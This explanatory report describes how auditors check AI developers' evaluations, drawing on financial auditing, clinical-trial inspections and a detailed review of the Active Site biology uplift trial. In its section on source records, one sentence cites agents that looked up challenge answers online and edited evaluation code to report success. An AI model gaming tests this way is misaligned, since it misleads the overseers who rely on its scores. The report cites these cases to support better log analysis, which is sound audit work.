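# Checking who and what was tested: external audits of AI developers' evaluations

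## What auditors check when they verify an evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or of what people can do with its help. Developers run evaluations before and after they release a model and publish results such as a score on programming tasks or the share of laboratory novices who completed a procedure with a chatbot's help. Outsiders see the results and some paragraphs on method, but not the study applicants the company turned away or the runs it threw out, so they have to take the description of the test largely on trust.

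An external auditor is an outside party that compares a developer's description of its evaluation with evidence, chiefly the records that the test left behind. An evaluator is an outside party that runs its own tests on a model; the same organisation sometimes fills both roles. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a US government report, draws a related distinction between "claim validation", which determines whether a system performs as its maker claims, and evaluation against criteria independent of those claims. Claim validation is easier to answer with a yes or no, and consumer protection law often supplies a remedy when a commercial claim is false. An audit of an evaluation is a narrow kind of claim validation, because the claim is about the test.

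Verifying evaluations is a new practice. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards institute NIST released for comment in January 2026, describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge". Auditors can borrow much of their method from financial auditing and clinical trials.

### The three questions

Auditors check whether the developer used the right population, whether the stated test conditions held, and whether the reported number follows from the records. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another, so it is useful to assess them separately.

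The evaluation population is the set of people, test cases or runs from which the developer computes the result. An eligibility rule states who or what can be included, such as "no laboratory training after secondary school". A sampling rule states how the developer chose from those eligible, such as taking all of them, a random 200, or the first 150 to answer an advertisement. Either rule can fail in ways that readers can't detect from the final score. For example, a graduate student in biology might get into a trial of novices, or the developer might drop forty tasks that would not run on its servers and compute the score from the rest.

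It also matters whether the test cases were new to the model. Some benchmark owners keep a held-out set of cases that the developer never receives, so the model cannot have trained on them. A similar problem can arise when testers adjust prompts and settings until a model performs well, then score it on the same items. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to use separate items for tuning and for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The network counts a failure to separate them among the most common and most damaging mistakes in this work. A score that includes tuning items is based on the wrong population, even though every item belongs to the benchmark.

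Test conditions are everything fixed about a run besides the test cases: the model version, its settings and tools, the budget of time or computation, the safeguards, network access, the scoring and the harness. The harness is the software that gives a model prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test, but usage varies. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the tools and prompts around the model a scaffold, and uses "harness" only for the infrastructure that hosts and grades the run. An auditor therefore has to find out which meaning a developer intends.

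Auditors need to check the model version with particular care, because the checkpoint (saved version of the model) that was tested may differ from the model that the public gets. The same checkpoint can also perform differently across hosting companies, because some reduce how much text the model can take in or store its numbers less precisely.

A usable statement of test conditions is specific enough for an auditor to check each detail against the logs. For example, in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They reported that the agents worked inside a Kali Linux container with a Bash shell and a Python interpreter, and that the instructions presented the work as cybersecurity without explicitly mentioning an evaluation.

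An evaluation's score can be wrong even when the right tasks were run under the intended conditions. Someone may have reported the best of six runs as though it were the only one, or trusted a faulty grading script. Some errors make the score too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, that understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Because of such errors, they want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

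These checks do not cover whether the test was worth running. A developer that accurately describes a multiple-choice quiz passes the audit, even though the quiz may be a poor guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Checking a test, repeating it and running another

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop the most capable AI models, sorts the work of outside assessors by its function:

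- **Confirmation.** Outsiders examine how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
- **Robustness.** Outsiders test the same safety claims by methods of their own choosing. METR, a research organisation, has its own task suites for measuring how well models do AI research autonomously.
- **Supplementation.** Outsiders lend the developer skills or staff, as when biosecurity specialists help to design an internal test. Their job is to help produce the evidence, and they need not check any claim.

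Repeating a developer's test counts as confirmation, while running a different test counts as robustness. If an evaluator gets a lower score with its own tasks, the developer may still have reported its own test honestly. Agreement between the two tests doesn't show that the developer carried out its test properly either, because different tests can support the same conclusion even if one of them enrolled the wrong people.

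Assessors can also replicate an evaluation by running the same prompts again with the same scoring, though they usually do this only for results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication may require a near-identical model version and full documentation, including the exact prompts, and both are often hard to get. Outputs also vary between runs, even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. A modest mismatch therefore does not prove that the developer misreported the result. A match shows that the result can be obtained, but the assessor still needs the developer's records to check whether the developer obtained it in the stated way, without discarding other runs.

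The other two forms of confirmation on the forum's list rely on documents. In a methodology review, experts judge whether a test's design suits its purpose. In a holistic review, they trace the reasoning from results to a conclusion about safety. The forum concedes that a methodology review cannot catch errors in how the developer implemented or ran the test, and that the documents behind a holistic review describe intended designs, which may differ from what the developer did. The main task of an audit is to compare the published account with the raw records of the test. This fits the forum's definition of confirmation well, but its list has no separate entry for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how deep an audit should go.

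### The order of the work

An auditor first needs a dated copy of the plan and its rules from before the test, because a developer who can still change the rules can make them fit any result. Preregistration is the strictest way to fix the plan in advance. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes it, testers draft, review and approve the experiments, and even the draft reports, before they start setting up the model.

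A developer may change its plan partway through an evaluation. For example, if recruitment is slow, it may decide in week three to admit people with one year of college biology. If it records the change with a date, that is an amendment. If it admits them without changing the written rule, that is a deviation, which means any difference between the evaluation as stated and as carried out. The 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes important changes made after the trial started, with reasons. Sometimes the published report has too little detail for auditors to check the evaluation against it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with a reporting standard and found that each included some useful details the others lacked.

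Auditors next check the full list of everyone who applied, every task in the benchmark, and every run that anyone started, because sampling from an incomplete list can mislead badly. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of American listed companies, describes the same problem in company accounts. If a firm leaves some purchases out of its books, it understates its debts, and an auditor who samples only the recorded debts will never find the missing ones. The auditor needs to sample from a source that includes the omitted items, such as the firm's later payments.

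A developer could enrol 160 people, drop ten who did badly with its chatbot, and report on the remaining 150. An auditor could read all 150 files and find nothing wrong, because the evidence is in the ten missing files. Records of payments to participants might reveal the omission, as might gaps in the participants' ID numbers. Bills for computing time could similarly reveal omitted runs of a model.

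The auditor then uses the list to reconcile the counts from eligible to analysed. For example, 400 people might apply, 230 fail the eligibility rule, and 20 decline, leaving 150 for the developer to randomize (assign to groups by chance). Each subtraction must be backed by names and reasons, and the final count must match the one in the results. The guideline by Hopewell and colleagues includes a flow diagram for tracking participants from enrolment to analysis, and its checklist also covers the losses and exclusions in each group, with reasons.

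Trial reports often give results for more than one group of people. The full analysis set contains all randomized participants, whether or not they finished. The per-protocol set contains only those who followed the plan closely enough to meet a stated standard. Moving people from one set to the other is risky because the people researchers exclude after assignment are unlikely to be typical of everyone in the study. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* makes this point about medicine.

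Auditors can track benchmark tasks in the same way, from those published to those attempted to those scored. They can also track runs if the testers labelled each log as a debugging, development or final run, as the international network recommends. An auditor who finds four logs labelled "final" but only one score in the report has reason to ask why.

The auditor compares a sample with the source records only after that, a step clinical inspectors call source data verification. A source record is the first record of a fact, such as a screening form or a run log. For a model, a good log holds the inputs, the outputs and the grader's work, together with the model version, the provider, the settings and an identifier for the exact code. Many problems are visible only in these records. The cases Kirgis and colleagues collected include agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online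 blogs, and others that altered the evaluation code to make it report success.

The PCAOB has sensible rules for this stage. Every item in the population should have a chance of selection. Where a single error would matter too much, the auditor examines all such items instead of sampling them. In a trial, the people excluded after randomization are an obvious choice for this full check. If a file is missing, the auditor first treats it as an error, and looks for other evidence only if that would change the conclusion. Either way, the auditor considers why the file is missing, since the reason may bear on the honesty of the people who kept it.

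The auditor then classifies the deviations by their effect on the result and their cause. A wrong date of birth on a form may change nothing, while the presence of a trained biologist among the novices is directly relevant to the result. If someone misunderstood an instruction, the error should be corrected, but if someone forged a form, files that the auditor has not opened may also be unreliable.

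As a last step, a careful auditor recomputes the result with and without the deviations and reports both figures. In the invented trial of 150 people, 75 used a chatbot and 75 had only the internet. The developer reports that 30 people in the chatbot group (40%) completed the procedure, against 21 in the internet group (28%). Eight participants turn out to have been ineligible because they had laboratory training. Six of them were in the chatbot group, where five succeeded, and two were in the internet group, where one succeeded. Without these eight, the rates are 25 out of 69 (36%) and 20 out of 73 (27%), and the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to about 9.

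### How much a sample of files can reveal

The recalculation assumes that the auditor knows about all eight. Suppose instead that the auditor has time for only 30 of the 150 files and picks them at random. To miss the problem altogether, the auditor has to draw all 30 from the 142 eligible people. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The chance of finding at least one ineligible person is then

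1 − C(142, 30) / C(150, 30) ≈ 0.84.

If 30 of the 150 files are sampled at random, the first of the eight people is left out with probability 120/150. Given that, the second is left out with probability 119/149, and so on down to 113/143 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives the probability that the sample misses all eight people, which is about 0.16.

The chance falls quickly when the auditor reads fewer files or when fewer people are ineligible:

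| Ineligible people among 150 | 10 files checked | 30 files checked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 84% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one ineligible person, the auditor would need to check 46 files if eight people were ineligible, and 117 if only two were. Random checks therefore catch widespread faults more reliably than rare ones. A rare fault can still matter in a small trial if the two ineligible people are in the same group and both succeed.

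A clean sample also doesn't prove that everyone in the trial was eligible. If an auditor checks 30 of 150 files and finds them all in order, the trial could still include a dozen ineligible people, since a random sample of 30 would miss all twelve about 6% of the time. If the auditor does find some, the usual practice in accounting is to project the error rate onto the whole population, so two ineligible people in 30 files suggest about ten in 150. But the projection doesn't identify the others, and nobody can recompute the result without knowing whom to exclude, so the auditor has to read the remaining 120 files.

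These figures hold only if the files are reliable. Suppose four of the eight ineligible people hid their training, so their screening forms show them as eligible. The auditor can detect only the other four, and the chance of finding at least one in 30 files drops from 84% to 59%. If all eight forms are wrong, the chance is zero, even if the auditor reads all 150 files. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

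Auditors can check a participant's background against evidence from outside the developer's file, such as a university transcript or an interview with the participant. A developer may also offer an attestation, which is a statement signed by a person or by hardware that a described process took place. Its value depends on what the signer could observe. If a recruiter signs that a participant had no laboratory training but knows this only from the participant's own form, the attestation adds no evidence beyond the form.

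## Clinical trial inspections: checking that participants were eligible

Drug trials have the most developed system for checking who took part. The company behind a drug, known as the sponsor, recruits hospitals and clinics as trial sites, and an investigator, usually a doctor, runs the trial at each one. Site staff enter facts about each patient in a case report form, and the sponsor computes the trial's result from those forms. An auditor can compare the forms with hospital notes, laboratory reports and pharmacy records. Many of these records would exist even without the trial, so they are better evidence of eligibility than a form filled in for the study.

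Monitors do most of this checking during the trial. They work for the sponsor but do not help run the trial at the site they check. The sponsor may also send auditors who are independent of the trial. Regulators do not routinely ask for these auditors' reports, which gives sponsors less reason to discourage frank ones. Government inspectors can also visit. In the United States, they come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug.

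The main international standard is the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, a text from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published in its own edition in 2026. According to EMA's web page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, the principles and first annex took effect on 23 July 2025. A second annex, which covers trials with remote visits or routine health data, takes effect on 15 January 2027.

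### Comparing the forms with the source records

Under the guideline, monitors verify that the investigator is enrolling only eligible people and check the reported data against source records, often by sampling. The previous version used the term "source documents". *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), from ACRP, a professional association for trial staff, shows that the new term, "source records", includes relevant metadata, such as the time of an entry, as well as data patients enter electronically and readings from wearable sensors.

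Investigators should define before the trial what counts as a source record and where it is kept. Otherwise a site with two conflicting readings could later pick the convenient one.

Suppose a trial of a blood-pressure drug has four entry conditions. For one invented patient, the monitor's comparison might look like this:

| Entry condition | Case report form | Source record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
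| Aged 18 to 75 | 75 | Date of birth in hospital record gives 75 | Met |
| Kidney filtration of at least 60 ml per minute | 64 | Laboratory report shows 46 | Not met |
| No blood thinner in the past 30 days | None taken | Pharmacy supplied one 12 days earlier | Unclear |
| Consent before any trial test | Signed on 3 March | Signature dated 4 March, blood test on 3 March | Not met |

Someone probably swapped two digits in the kidney result. The site can correct the form if the original entry stays visible, but the corrected result shows that the patient was ineligible and should not have been enrolled. The pharmacy record is less conclusive because the patient may never have taken the tablets, so the monitor has to ask the investigator. Criteria that exclude people are often hard to check because the hospital's notes may not include a drug that another clinic prescribed. The guideline therefore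 makes investigators responsible for reviewing outside data relevant to eligibility, including other institutions' records.

FDA inspectors make similar comparisons. As Charles Seife (2015) describes in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, they spend several days at a site and check that the investigator followed the protocol (the trial's written plan), that patients consented, and that an ethics board approved the research. They may also compare the investigator's notes in hospital records with the data the site sent to the sponsor.

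False source records can defeat this comparison, just as false screening forms can. Seife recounts a case in which a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide that a patient in a chemotherapy trial had impaired kidney and liver function. The first dose killed the patient. The researcher pleaded guilty to fraud and criminally negligent homicide and received a 71-month prison sentence.

### What it costs to check everything

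Sponsors traditionally checked most or all of the data this way. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates that these checks cost 25% to 40% of a trial's budget.

The I-SPY COVID trial offers an unusually direct measure of what that money buys. The trial tested 11 treatments in 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19. Because of the pandemic, it ran without source data verification and relied on a short daily checklist, some automatic transfer of hospital data, and central review. A federal funder then asked for extensive verification after the treatment arms had closed. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, report what the monitors found in the records of 333 patients:

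- They checked 340,532 data fields and found errors in 1,234 of them, or 0.36%.
- The corrections moved the recorded day of recovery for nine patients, by a median of two days, but changed no conclusion about any drug.
- They found two adverse events that nobody had recorded, and no new protocol deviations.
- The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 for each error.

This is good evidence that checking every field can be poor value in a trial that collects its data carefully, but weaker evidence that sponsors can do without verification. The trial had other safeguards, including central checks on consent forms, and Abbasi and colleagues were assessing their own system. Sites and monitors also chose which patients to check, mostly without a formal rule, so a site could have steered monitors away from a file with problems. The error rate in health histories, which often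 determine eligibility, was 1.3%, more than three times the overall rate.

Monitors compare records by eye and make mistakes, but nobody knows how many errors this kind of checking misses. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on its quality and found none that measured its accuracy in absolute terms. The studies compared one way of checking with another, so they didn't count errors that both methods missed.

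### Choosing which sites to check

The ICH guideline favours risk-based monitoring, which concentrates effort on the data and sites where an error would matter most. Eligibility is usually a high priority. Analysts check the combined data from all sites for missing values, outliers and unexpectedly little variation, and can then send monitors to the sites that stand out. For example, a clinic where forty patients all have nearly the same blood pressure would justify a visit. If early checks find problems, the monitors can check a larger sample.

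*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (2017) reports that monitors feared they would miss systematic errors if they visited sites less often. The paper recommends central data checks to complement the visits.

The FDA also has to choose which trial sites to inspect. It carried out 644 site inspections in the 2013 fiscal year. Sponsors' reports should list patients with important deviations by site, which gives the agency one way to see where problems cluster. Sites with many patients are natural candidates too, because they contribute more to the result. But if inspectors choose sites where problems look likely, the share of bad sites they find will be higher than the share in the trial as a whole.

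### Which deviations matter, and who hears about them

FDA regulations do not define a protocol deviation. The agency proposed a definition in *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), but in August 2026 its website still listed this guidance as a draft, "Not for implementation". Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders seek clarity, use of international standards in FDA protocol deviations guidance* that industry groups had asked for clearer wording and more use of the international standards they already follow.

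The draft and the ICH guideline define an important deviation in almost the same way, as one that might significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. The FDA's examples include enrolling someone who fails a key eligibility criterion. A visit slightly outside the planned dates would normally be minor. A missing signature on a list of site staff is probably not a deviation at all, because few protocols go into such detail.

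Sponsors should set the criteria for importance in advance, though the FDA would let them update the list as data come in. That leaves some room to play down an awkward deviation. The draft therefore asks sponsors to submit a dataset of every deviation, marked to show which ones they considered important, so that the agency can judge for itself. For drug trials, the proposed reporting works as follows:

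| Who reports | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Sponsor | All deviations, with important ones highlighted | By deadlines that the sponsor sets, for example within days for important ones and at the next monitoring visit for the rest |
| Investigator | Ethics board | Important deviations | On identifying them, where possible |
| Sponsor | FDA | Important deviations in the study report, and all deviations in the dataset | With the application to sell the drug |

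The FDA may therefore learn about ineligible patients only after the trial has ended. The ICH guideline calls for earlier notice when a sponsor finds problems likely to significantly affect patients or the reliability of the results. The sponsor should then notify the regulator, the ethics board or both, as local rules require.

An investigator sometimes wants to make a deliberate exception, such as enrolling one patient who is over the age limit. The investigator should first get the sponsor's approval and, under existing US regulations, must get the ethics board's, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to patients. The enrolment counts as a deviation even with both approvals.

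### Ineligible patients in the analysis

Under the ICH guideline, sponsors should define in advance who belongs in each analysis set and document the reason for every exclusion. An ineligible patient who has been randomized normally stays in the full analysis set, but the sponsor can exclude them from the per-protocol set.

Removing ineligible patients can create a false effect if monitors check one group more thoroughly than the other. Suppose 30 of 75 patients recover in each group, so the drug does nothing. Each group includes five ineligible patients, none of whom recovers. If the monitor reads only the drug group's files and the sponsor drops the five she finds, that group's recovery rate rises from 40% to 43%, while the other group's stays at 40%. Each exclusion would be correct, but the apparent benefit would come entirely from checking only one group.

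Late changes are similarly risky because once the sponsor knows who received which treatment, it can see which exclusions would help its drug. The guideline allows changes to the data or the planned analysis at that stage only in exceptional circumstances, and the study report should disclose them.

### When an inspection changes the regulator's view

The FDA grades each inspection. "No action indicated" means inspectors found no substantial violations, and "voluntary action indicated" means they found violations that do not call for sanctions. The worst grade, "official action indicated", went to about 2% of the 644 site inspections in 2013. The FDA typically ignores data from a site with this grade when it judges whether a drug is safe and effective. It can also send the investigator a public warning letter or start proceedings to disqualify them from research.

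In RECORD 4, a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban after orthopaedic surgery, inspectors gave the worst grade to eight of the 16 sites they inspected. According to Seife, they found evidence that staff had systematically discarded medical records, falsified information, and learned without authorization which treatment patients were receiving. They also had concerns about the randomization. The FDA judged the entire study unreliable. Leaving out the eight sites would not have solved the problem, because any sites that inspectors hadn't visited might have been just as bad. Once a site has thrown away a patient's records, nobody can establish whether that patient was eligible.

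The FDA faced a harder decision over a large trial of another anticoagulant, apixaban. One site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's data, the reduction in deaths with apixaban was no longer statistically significant. FDA investigators recommended also excluding 23 other suspect Chinese sites, and without all 24 the result became significant again. Removing patients usually makes a result less certain, so the 23 extra sites had presumably shown a weaker benefit than the rest. The result was so close to the significance threshold that it depended on which sites were excluded. In August 2014 the drug's label still gave the mortality result from the full dataset.

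### How little reached the journals

In a study for *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Seife examined what happens to such findings after the FDA makes them. He and his students collected documents from 1998 to 2013 on 421 inspections that received the worst grade. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that the team could identify only 101. In *Slate* (2015), he explained that they worked out some of the hidden names by comparing the documents with trial databases and searching the web. They linked 57 published trials to specific violations.

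Of those 57 trials, 42 (74%) had protocol violations, 35 (61%) had inadequate or inaccurate records, and 22 (39%) involved false information. The 74% covers any failure to follow the protocol, so it does not measure how many trials enrolled ineligible people. It also does not apply to trials in general, because every trial in the study had at least one site with the worst grade.

The 57 trials produced 78 journal articles, and only three (4%) mentioned the problems that inspectors had found. Most authors probably knew about the problems, since 59 of the articles came out at least six months after the inspection, and researchers usually receive a list of the problems within a day. The three mentions were brief. One article excluded several patients from an analysis because monitoring had "raised questions in regard to certain data" at one site. According to the FDA documents, nobody enrolled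 at that site had met the inclusion criteria, and the researcher had fabricated chest X-rays. Seife found no later corrections or retractions for any of the trials.

Some of the other articles may have left out the bad data without saying so, but readers couldn't tell which ones. Seife accepts that not every violation needs a mention in print. The French drug bulletin Prescrire followed up on RECORD 4 in June 2015 and found that six systematic reviews and 86 articles in the Medline database had cited its main paper. A citation doesn't prove that a review relied on the data, but the paper contained no warning about the FDA's verdict.

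The FDA does not usually tell journals about its worst findings. It withholds the names of affected trials because it regards them as confidential commercial information.

### What a voluntary audit lacks

An auditor invited by an AI developer has much less power than an FDA inspector. Under the ICH guideline, a trial site agrees, before it enrols anyone, to keep its records and open them to monitors, auditors and regulators. Patients consent to this access when they join. The sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, since it could then make changes that nobody would detect. A developer running a trial of AI help for novices could adopt all these rules. But unless a law or contract requires it to, the developer can delete the screening forms or refuse to show them.

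The FDA can also disregard a site's data or a whole study based on what it finds, and a sponsor that needs approval for its drug can't ignore that decision. A voluntary auditor can decline to endorse a result, but the developer may still publish it. However, voluntary auditors can improve on the FDA's record of disclosure if they agree with the developer before the work starts that they will publish their findings, including the number of ineligible participants and the result with those participants excluded.

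## Trials of AI help for laboratory novices

An AI model can answer biology questions well and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. METR (2026), which had a researcher on the team of the main trial described here, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into practical work. Researchers study this with uplift trials, which give one group of novices AI models and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how many in each group succeed.

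Trained biologists in the AI group would inflate the measured benefit, while those in the internet group would hide it.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

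Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) managed this, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). If the models made no difference, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the AI group would be 0.759. This is the P value, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

This doesn't show that the models were useless. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, estimates that the success rate with AI was likely between 0.69 and 2.4 times the internet group's.

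Active Site acted here as an evaluator, since it doesn't develop AI models. An auditor would ask it the same questions they would ask a developer, and its paper contains more of the answers than most papers do.

### Who counted as a novice

Applicants had to be adults who were available for the whole study and could follow written protocols in English. They could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR, a method for measuring genetic material. The team advertised at local universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events.

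The trial's participants knew more science than the word "novice" might suggest. Half came from biological fields and another third from other scientific or technical fields. On a reasoning test that 127 of them took at the end, both groups averaged about 115, where the norm is 100. This is consistent with the eligibility rule, which limits time at the bench but not classroom study. But it limits how far the result applies to people with no scientific background.

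The rule could mean two weeks in total or two weeks in each technique. A student who had spent fourteen afternoons in practical classes would have about seven working days of experience and could honestly claim to qualify. An auditor would need to know how staff handled such cases and whether they did so consistently.

Hong and colleagues state that everyone met the criteria, but they do not describe how anyone checked, and they mention no transcripts, references or interviews. They did measure experience with a survey scored from 0 to 30, on which 84% of participants scored 10 or less. However, the survey was self-reported, and it can't have been the screening tool because participants filled it in at the fifth session, after the team had assigned them to groups. The researchers also do not convert survey scores into weeks of experience. The published evidence therefore doesn't show that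 anyone verified eligibility beyond what participants said about themselves.

Some applicants had a reason to understate their experience. The study offered hourly pay for eight weeks and a bonus for finishing, which could tempt a biology student who had already done a month of laboratory work. But skilled participants seem to have been rare. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and fewer than a fifth of each group succeeded at molecular cloning. A practised molecular biologist would probably have done better.

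Self-reported experience also did not predict success at cell culture, the only task for which the team tested this. That is mildly reassuring about people who admitted in the survey that they had slightly exceeded the two-week limit, but not about people who hid their experience.

An auditor with little time could start with the nine people who completed the core tasks, since each of them changes a group's success rate by more than a percentage point. Even the worst finding would not make the primary result statistically significant. If all five successful people in the internet group were ineligible and all four in the AI group were novices, the success rates would be 0 out of 71 and 4 out of 77, and the trial's statistical test would give a P value of about 0.07.

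### Reconciling the counts

The paper's text and tables start with the 153 people who entered the trial. They don't report how many people applied or how many were turned away by staff, so a reader can't do the first part of the reconciliation that auditors rely on. The team had aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts.

According to the paper's text, 82% of participants came from scientific or technical fields, but its table of educational backgrounds puts 134 of the 153 (88%) in that category. The team may have sorted the fields in two ways. The difference doesn't affect the result, but an auditor would still ask about it because it might come from two versions of the participant file.

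Other mismatches can be reconciled. For example, Active Site writes that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper gives 21 of 22. Both counts can be right, because the three core tasks have 17 steps in total and a fourth task adds five more.

### Assignment that outsiders can check

A trial can enrol the right people and still be biased in how it assigns them to groups. Someone who wanted AI to look useful could run the random assignment program twenty times and keep the run that put the most capable people in the AI group. Publishing the program would not expose this, because each run would be properly random.

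Active Site's procedure makes this kind of selection much harder:

1. The team registered in advance, on the public registry AsPredicted, the times whose random numbers it would use.
2. The random numbers came from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public service that issues a signed and timestamped random number every minute. Nobody can predict these numbers or replace them afterwards without leaving a trace.
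3. An independent statistician fed the numbers into a program that the team has since published. The program split the people in the morning and afternoon sessions separately, half to each group.
4. The statistician loaded the result directly into the study database, which concealed it from staff.

Anyone with the participant list, the registered times and the program can repeat the calculation. If somebody had moved a participant from one group to the other, the result would not match the study's records. The procedure is therefore tamper-evident, although it does not prevent anyone from changing an assignment.

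The check works only if the participant list was final before the beacon issued its number. Otherwise, someone could reorder the names until the people they favoured landed in the AI group, which is the same problem as with the twenty runs. The team could rule this out by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list in advance. Hong and colleagues do not mention one, so an auditor would ask for a dated copy of the list in its original order.

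Verifiable assignment is useful when the groups turn out uneven. In this trial, 15 people in the AI group had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with seven in the internet group. Readers might suspect that someone arranged this. If they can reproduce the assignment from the beacon's numbers, chance is the better explanation.

### Blinded scoring

Each participant submitted samples under a secret code. Two coordinators who knew the group assignments collected the samples, mixed those from both groups, and passed them to assessors who did not know which group each came from. Instruments made most of the measurements, and the team compared the readings with numerical thresholds. In two tasks, participants submitted their own figures or analysis, and staff verified them. The team wrote its analysis code before it learned who was in which group.

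Participants knew which group they were in, and the two groups worked in separate spaces. Active Site says safety officers watched the participants throughout. The officers could presumably see whether participants were using chatbots, yet according to the paper, all staff except the two coordinators were blinded. An auditor would want to know who the safety officers were and whether any of them also scored samples.

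### What changed along the way

Hong and colleagues disclose several changes to the plan and one breach of the rules by participants:

| Change or breach | When | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Easier standard for moving on from the warm-up task | Day 2 | Who could attempt the core tasks |
| Required DNA yield cut to a fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample | Success at molecular cloning |
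| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added | 7 and 18 August | The AI help that participants received |
| Threshold for virus production cut to a fifth | After the study, before unblinding | The primary outcome |
| Different statistical test | Before unblinding | P values |
| AI use by four people in the internet group | During the study | The contrast between the groups |

The first five are amendments and the AI use is a deviation. An ethics board approved the protocol and all its amendments.

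The lower threshold for virus production deserves the closest look because success at that task is part of the primary outcome. The team explains that it had given participants too little material to reach the original target, and that it based the new one on what its own staff could achieve. The analysts did not know which group had produced which sample, so they could not knowingly pick a threshold that favoured one group. But with only nine successes in total, one or two participants near the threshold could shift the comparison. An auditor should recompute the result with the original threshold and report both versions.

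Adding new models during the trial is a milder problem. The plan allowed the AI group to use any model from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, so the additions followed it, but they changed the test conditions. Participants had GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the result is an average across sessions with different models available.

The internet group's AI use is harder to establish. The team blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, then asked participants at the end whether they had used one. In the internet group, 65 people said never, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. The reported figure of 4 in 76 is therefore a minimum. If all seven who gave no answer had used AI, the figure would be 11, or 14% of the group. Such use would make the two groups more alike and could hide a benefit from AI. The team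 reports that leaving out the four people who reported using AI changed none of its conclusions.

An auditor could compare the answers with the activity logs from the study's laptops. Those logs would not record what a participant asked a chatbot on their own phone at home. The study's rules banned this, but only the participants could say whether they had obeyed.

### How the choice of population changes the result

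The full analysis set contains all 153 participants. The per-protocol set contains 128. To enter it, a person had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or complete all five tasks early, and had to have used the assigned resources at least once. The two sets give similar answers on the primary outcome but different ones on cell culture:

| Outcome | Population | AI group | Internet group | P value |
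|---|---|---|---|---|
| All core tasks | All 153 | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| All core tasks | Per-protocol 128 | 4 of 64 (6.3%) | 5 of 64 (7.8%) | 0.754 |
| Cell culture | All 153 | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture | Per-protocol 128 | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

Excluding 25 people from the analysis makes the cell culture result statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Thirteen of them were in the AI group and 12 in the internet group, and two in each group had succeeded. Because the other 21 had failed, the exclusions raised both groups' success rates and widened the gap from about 14 percentage points to 17. Anyone free to decide whether to exclude these people after seeing the numbers could therefore decide whether to report a significant result.

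Active Site removed most of that freedom. Its plan made the full analysis set primary, and the paper reports results for both that set and the per-protocol set. A committee of three people who did not know the group assignments decided who belonged in the per-protocol set, using attendance logs and the times at which people completed tasks. Hong and colleagues call the committee independent, though they also thank one of its members for help with study design and operations. This is a small concern, because the attendance rule left the committee little to decide.

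A larger limitation is that the per-protocol set filters people only by participation. Anyone who attended often enough would stay in the set, including someone in the internet group who used AI at home or a trained biologist who had lied about their experience. Attendance can also depend on the treatment. If a chatbot stopped some struggling participants from giving up, the people left in the AI group would differ from those left in the internet group, even if the two groups were the same size.

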